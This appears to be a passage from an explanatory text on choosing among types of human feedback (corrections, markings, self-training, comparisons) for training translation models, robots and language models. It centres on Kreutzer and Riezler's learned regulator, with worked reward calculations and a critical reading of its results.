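In the pipelines described so far, people wrote the rules that assign labels, such as Meta's rule for when to edit a tool message. Kreutzer and Riezler (2019), in *Self-Regulated Interactive Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, tried to learn such a rule for machine translation, using networks far smaller than current language models. For each sentence, a second network, the regulator, read the source and a draft translation and chose which kind of feedback the translation model would receive.

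### Gain divided by cost

The regulator had up to four options.

| Feedback | What the human does | What the model learns from | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full correction | Corrects the draft | The corrected translation | Characters edited |
| Marking | Clicks on correct words | The marked words only | Words clicked |
| Self-training | Nothing | Its own draft | 0 |
| Skipping | Nothing | Nothing | 0 |

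A full correction is a supervised edit. In self-training, the model learns to reproduce its own draft while training randomly switches off parts of its attention mechanism. Simply treating every draft as correct would quickly make the model overconfident.

The regulator's reward for choosing a type of feedback is

$$r=\frac{\Delta}{c+\alpha}$$

where $\Delta$ is the change in the translation model's validation score after it learns from the feedback, and $c$ is the cost of the feedback. The constant $\alpha$, which the researchers set to 1, prevents division by zero and represents a basic cost for any update. The validation score is BLEU, which measures how many of a translation's words and sequences of up to four words also appear in a human reference translation, with a penalty for translations that are too short. It runs from 0 to 100.

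Kreutzer and Riezler give examples of a correction that took 59 character edits and a marking that took 9 clicks. The gains below are invented, and only their proportions matter.

| Feedback | Cost | Gain in BLEU | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full correction | 59 | 0.030 | 0.030 / 60 = 0.0005 |
| Marking | 9 | 0.010 | 0.010 / 10 = 0.0010 |
| Self-training | 0 | 0.002 | 0.002 / 1 = 0.0020 |

The correction improves the model most but earns the smallest reward. To match the other rewards, it would need six times the gain of the marking and 60 times the gain of self-training.

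Dividing the gain by the effort makes sense when a developer has a fixed budget of effort and more inputs than it can cover. If gains simply add up, 590 units of effort cover ten corrections, for a gain of 0.30, or 65 markings, for a gain of 0.65. But a developer with few inputs may want the most from each one. In robotics, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) subtracts the cost from the information gained and uses the difference to decide when to stop asking. If one BLEU point is worth 4,000 edits to the developer, the correction in the table has a net value of 120 − 59 = 61 and the marking 40 − 9 = 31, so the correction is now the better choice.

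### One round of training

The translation model had already learned from 5.9 million German-English sentence pairs. Kreutzer and Riezler then adapted it to TED talks, in rounds of 32 sentences:

1. The regulator reads each German sentence with its draft translation and gives every type of feedback a probability.
2. The program samples one type for each sentence, obtains the feedback and records its cost.
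3. The translation model makes a single update from all 32 sentences.
4. The program translates the validation set again and calculates the change in BLEU.
5. The regulator's own update makes well-rewarded choices more probable.

The researchers simulated all feedback by comparing each draft with an existing human translation. They measured the effort of a correction as the number of character edits between the two texts. To simulate a marking, a program marked the longest passage that the two texts shared, or several passages if they tied for longest.

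This simulation probably overstates the effort corrections take. Correcting the draft "I was able to create the images you now see" took 59 edits because the reference phrased the whole sentence differently. A human editor might have only replaced "features" with "properties".

It also makes good drafts a lot of work to mark. If only the last word of a 20-word draft is wrong, marking the correct words takes 19 clicks, while correcting the error may take only a few keystrokes. A regulator that took the draft into account could have saved effort by choosing correction for nearly perfect translations and marking for worse ones.

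### Half the gain for a fraction of the cost

The trained regulators chose from two options (correction and marking), three (adding self-training) or four (also adding skipping). The table shows averages over three runs on a separate test set of TED talks. Annotation effort is measured in edits and clicks, up to the point where the validation score was best.

| Feedback | BLEU | Gain | Human cost |
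|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 24.84 | – | – |
| Full corrections only | 25.60 | 0.76 | 417,000 |
| Markings only | 25.10 | 0.26 | 32,000 |
| Self-training only | 25.33 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Regulator, two options | 25.27 | 0.43 | 88,000 |
| Regulator, three options | 25.23 | 0.39 | 18,000 |
| Regulator, four options | 25.23 | 0.39 | 68,000 |

Kreutzer and Riezler summarize these results as a gain of 0.6 BLEU for 417,000 character edits with full corrections, and gains of 0.4 to 0.5 with up to 23 times less annotator effort with the regulators. The 0.6 fits the validation set, where full corrections gained 0.65. On the test set, the regulators achieved only a little more than half the gain of full corrections. Only the regulator with three options reduced effort by a factor of 23, while the other two reduced it by factors of about five and six. Since the three-option regulator gained half as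 much as full corrections, its gain per unit of effort was about 12 times as high.

Self-training alone required no human effort and scored slightly higher on the test set than every regulator, although the differences are about as large as the variation between runs. The regulators' requests for human feedback therefore brought no measurable improvement in test score.

The best choice also depended on the annotation budget. The regulators improved the validation score faster than full corrections for the first 80,000 to 120,000 edits, after which full corrections scored higher. A developer who could collect more edits than that and wanted the best translations would have done better to correct everything.

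### From talks to books

Kreutzer and Riezler next tested whether a regulator trained on TED talks could choose feedback for books. They reset the translation model to its state before adaptation, froze the regulators, and made one pass through 46,770 sentence pairs from books. The model scored 14.19 BLEU before this training. It reached 15.00 with the two-option regulator, 14.80 with each of the other regulators, 14.87 with full corrections and 14.73 with self-training.

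The researchers suggest that corrections helped less on books because published book translations are less literal. The two-option regulator's lead is small and comes from a single run. The researchers also report a billion edits for full corrections, or more than 21,000 per sentence, so the effort figures for books are probably wrong and can't support any claim about saved effort.

They also compared the regulators with active learning, in which the model's uncertainty determines which inputs people label. They measured uncertainty as the average entropy of the model's predictions for each draft, which is high when the model spreads probability over many words. They corrected the most uncertain 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of each batch. Correcting half the sentences worked as well as correcting all of them, but the regulators achieved higher validation scores with less labelling effort.

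That comparison favours the regulators because the active learner could learn only from fully corrected sentences. Self-training alone gained 0.54 BLEU on books, so an active learner that also trained on its own drafts might have closed much of the gap. The result is therefore better evidence for using feedback that takes little human effort than for learning when to use it.

### Whether the regulator used the input

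The regulator with three options used self-training most of the time. After about 100 rounds of exploration, the proportions of feedback types in each batch hardly changed. Kreutzer and Riezler therefore compared the regulator with an epsilon-greedy rule, whose choice doesn't depend on the input sentence. With probability $1-\varepsilon$, the rule chooses the feedback type with the highest average reward so far. Otherwise, it picks one of the others at random.

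They tried five values of $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.9. The regulator's scores, plotted against cost, looked very much like those of the rule with $\varepsilon=0.25$, which explores a quarter of the time. With three types of feedback, that rule would assign the type with the highest reward to about 24 of the 32 sentences in a batch, and each of the other two types to about four.

The researchers concluded that the regulator was setting a ratio of feedback types for each batch rather than responding to the difficulty of individual sentences, and that this ratio matters more than which sentences receive which feedback. If that were generally true, a developer could set an overall mix, as in the experiments on demonstrations and preferences, without routing rules.

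The published examples are consistent with the idea that the regulator's choices did not depend on the input. It chose self-training for a draft that read "It attacks their wallets and gives him a twist". The German meant that a woman reached into her purse and handed someone a twenty. It requested a full correction for the sentence about images, which was already understandable. There are only three examples, selected at random, and the third shows a marking. But a rule based on the quality of the draft would have made the opposite choices in the first two.

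Similar learning curves are weaker evidence than the regulator's choices, because two policies can label different sentences and still reach the same score at the same cost. Even if this regulator did ignore the input, a better one might have benefited from using it. Three features of the experiment could have prevented this regulator from learning to use the input.

#### Shared credit

All 32 sentences in a batch share the same $\Delta$, because the translation model makes one update from all of them. Kreutzer and Riezler point out that this makes it harder for the regulator to credit individual sentences. If BLEU rises by 0.03, each self-trained sentence gets a reward of 0.03 and a corrected sentence with 59 edits gets 0.0005, even if the correction produced the entire gain. When BLEU falls, the choices that took the least human effort get the largest penalties, whatever caused the drop.

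A skipped sentence also gets the full 0.03, although the translation model learned nothing from it. This may explain why the four-option regulator mostly chose to skip. A regulator would have to detect slightly larger gains in batches where one or two sentences of a particular kind were corrected to learn that corrections help with that kind. The researchers had cut the batch size from 64 to 32 to reduce this problem, but 32 sentences still leave a lot of noise.

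#### Immediate gains

The reward measures the change in BLEU directly after one update. Kreutzer and Riezler consider this bias towards immediate effects desirable when a person is working with the model, but they acknowledge that the regulators sacrifice long-term improvement. A regulator with this reward could miss differences between sentences when their benefits take time to appear. For example, a correction might teach the model part of a technical term that it needs several more examples to use reliably. That first correction earns almost no reward, even though the later gain depends on it. Full corrections overtook the regulators late in training, as we would expect if the reward undervalued slow improvements.

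#### Free self-training

Self-training has a cost of zero, so it beats a 59-edit correction unless the correction's gain is more than 60 times as large. Few sentences are likely to show a difference that large, so a regulator could predict exactly which sentences would benefit most from correction and still choose self-training for nearly all of them. If self-training had a cost of 9, the correction's gain would only have to be more than six times as large.

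Kreutzer and Riezler acknowledge they may have overestimated the cost of corrections and underestimated that of self-training. This explanation can't apply to the two-option regulator, because it had no free option. However, they published the comparison with the epsilon-greedy rule only for the three-option regulator.

The researchers cite an earlier experiment to support the idea that the mix of feedback types matters more than which sentences are selected. *Active Learning for Interactive Neural Machine Translation of Data Streams* (Peris and Casacuberta, 2018) simulated a Spanish-English translator who corrected a selected share of sentences. The selection methods required similar effort to reach a given quality, but all of them beat random selection, so the choice of sentences did make some difference. The experiment also couldn't test a mix of feedback types, because correction was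 the only human feedback.

A more direct test would keep the regulator's mix of feedback types in each batch but randomly reassign them among the 32 sentences. If the translations were just as good, the regulator's choices for individual sentences would have added nothing. Kreutzer and Riezler don't report such a test.

Even a clear result would be hard to extend to language models in general. Every input in this experiment was a sentence to translate, and any of the options could be used for each. Prompts for a language model can include both a multiplication and a condolence note, and a program can't check whether the note is warm, whatever mix of labels is chosen. The finding is more relevant to choices among similar prompts, such as which of a thousand emails to edit.

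### When people choose the feedback

*Correct Me If You Can*, a follow-up by Kreutzer, Riezler and Nathaniel Berger, replaced the simulation with ten human annotators. They corrected about 1,000 translated sentences from TED talks and marked the errors in about 1,000 others. Training on either set raised BLEU from 23.9 to 24.6, but correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking one. Training on only a fifth of the corrections, to match the effort of marking, raised BLEU to just 24.1.

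These results support using low-effort feedback, at least for translation, although markings became the more efficient choice only after about 5.5 hours of annotation. The benefit of corrections may also have been larger than measured, because annotators' corrections were often acceptable but different from the reference translations used for scoring.

Counting edits and clicks is a flawed way to measure annotators' effort because it leaves out reading and thinking. In the same study, corrections required 0.6 actions per character and markings 0.03, a ratio of 20 to 1, but corrections took only five times as long.

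In another part of the study, annotators could choose whether to correct or mark each sentence, and they chose marking 61.9 percent of the time. On 15 repeated sentences, their choices agreed no more than expected by chance (Krippendorff's alpha was −0.008, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers inferred that there was no obvious rule for when one method was better.

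When asked, however, the annotators most often said they corrected a sentence if words were missing or in the wrong order, and marked it if individual words were wrong. Marking can't show where a missing word belongs, so the type of error should affect the choice. The annotators may not have followed their own rule consistently, or too few of the repeated sentences may have had errors that made the choice clear.

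### Adding comparisons

Kreutzer and Riezler did not include preference comparisons, mentioning them only as a possible extension. The same reward could accommodate them, but it would need a different measure of annotator effort. If choosing the better of two translations took one click, the reward would divide its gain by 2 and the gain from the 59-edit correction by 60. The comparison would seem to take one-thirtieth of the effort, even though the annotator had to read both translations. In the onPanda experiment, ranking four responses took nearly as long on average as editing one.

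Robotics research has gone further in choosing between comparisons and other feedback. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) selects the feedback type expected to reveal the most about what the person wants, a measure called expected information gain. In simple grid worlds, demonstrations were very informative at first but soon added little. Comparisons were less efficient but eventually provided more information. This resembles the advice to begin with demonstrations and spend more on preferences as the budget grows, but the tasks are too different for one result to confirm the other.

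The best feedback type also depends on who gives the feedback. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that demonstrations were most informative when people acted almost perfectly in line with their goals, while comparisons gained an advantage when people made more errors. A learned selector might therefore need information about the available labellers as well as the input.

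Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a method for robots that considers approval, corrections, rankings, demonstrations and even the direction of a person's gaze. It selects the format $f$ that maximizes

$$\frac{\psi(f)}{V_f\,C(f)}+\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n_f+\epsilon}}$$

Here $\psi(f)$ is the probability that the person will answer in format $f$, $C(f)$ is the cost, $t$ is the current round and $n_f$ is how many times the robot has received that format. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. $V_f$ measures the gap between the human feedback and what the robot has learned from it. Anand and Saisubramanian call this the information gain, but the formula divides by it and so favours formats that leave a small gap.

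Suppose a correction has $\psi=0.6$, $V=0.2$ and $C=3$, while a ranking has $\psi=0.9$, $V=0.6$ and $C=1$. The first term is 1.0 for the correction and 1.5 for the ranking. But if the robot has received ten rankings and one correction by round 20, the second term raises the correction's total to about 2.7 and the ranking's to about 2.0, so the robot asks for a correction. The second term makes the robot more likely to try formats it has seldom used, much as Misra and colleagues' late ensemble gives extra chances to models with few trials.

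The method first selects a batch of situations in which the robot has most to learn, then uses one type of feedback for the whole batch. It therefore changes the type of feedback over time but doesn't match it to each input, which was also true of Kreutzer and Riezler's regulator in practice. Anand and Saisubramanian tested the method only in simulation and assumed that any feedback a person gave was accurate.

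### Fixed rules in recent language-model training

No language-model study published since 2025 appears to learn which type of human feedback to request for each prompt. The closest work uses fixed rules or learns to choose something else. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model to find examples that a language model has probably mislabelled and sends those to people. The method chooses which examples people check, as Skywork did with preference pairs, but not what kind of label they provide.

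*SRFT* (2025) combines demonstrations and reinforcement learning in one training stage and adjusts the weight on imitation by a formula:

$$w=0.5\,e^{-H}$$

$H$ is the entropy of the model's predictions. The weight falls from 0.5 when the model is certain to about 0.18 at $H=1$, which limits the disruption from demonstrations that differ greatly from what the model would write. The formula stays fixed during training, and the weight changes with $H$.

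*SWE-growth* (2026), which trains software engineering agents, comes closer to routing individual tasks. The model first learns from a teacher's demonstrations and its own successful attempts, then tries the selected tasks again. A task goes on to reinforcement learning if the new attempts include both successes and failures and the model's success rate is still below the teacher's estimated rate. If the teacher's estimated rate is 70 percent, a task with three successes in eight attempts would qualify, but one with six would not. The rule doesn't use a learned estimate of which label would help most.

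A fixed rule of this kind needs only the model's attempts at each task. Kreutzer and Riezler's reward requires scoring the model on the whole validation set after every batch, so the model had to translate 2,385 sentences to evaluate an update from 32. Someone also had to translate those sentences by hand to provide the references. If each reference took 59 edits, an illustrative figure, the full set would take about 141,000 edits, nearly eight times the total feedback effort of the regulator that required the least. The developer could reuse the references for later models, and training on full corrections needed the same validation set to decide when to stop. For future studies with real users, Kreutzer and Riezler suggest training models to estimate how much effort feedback would take and how much improvement it would bring.
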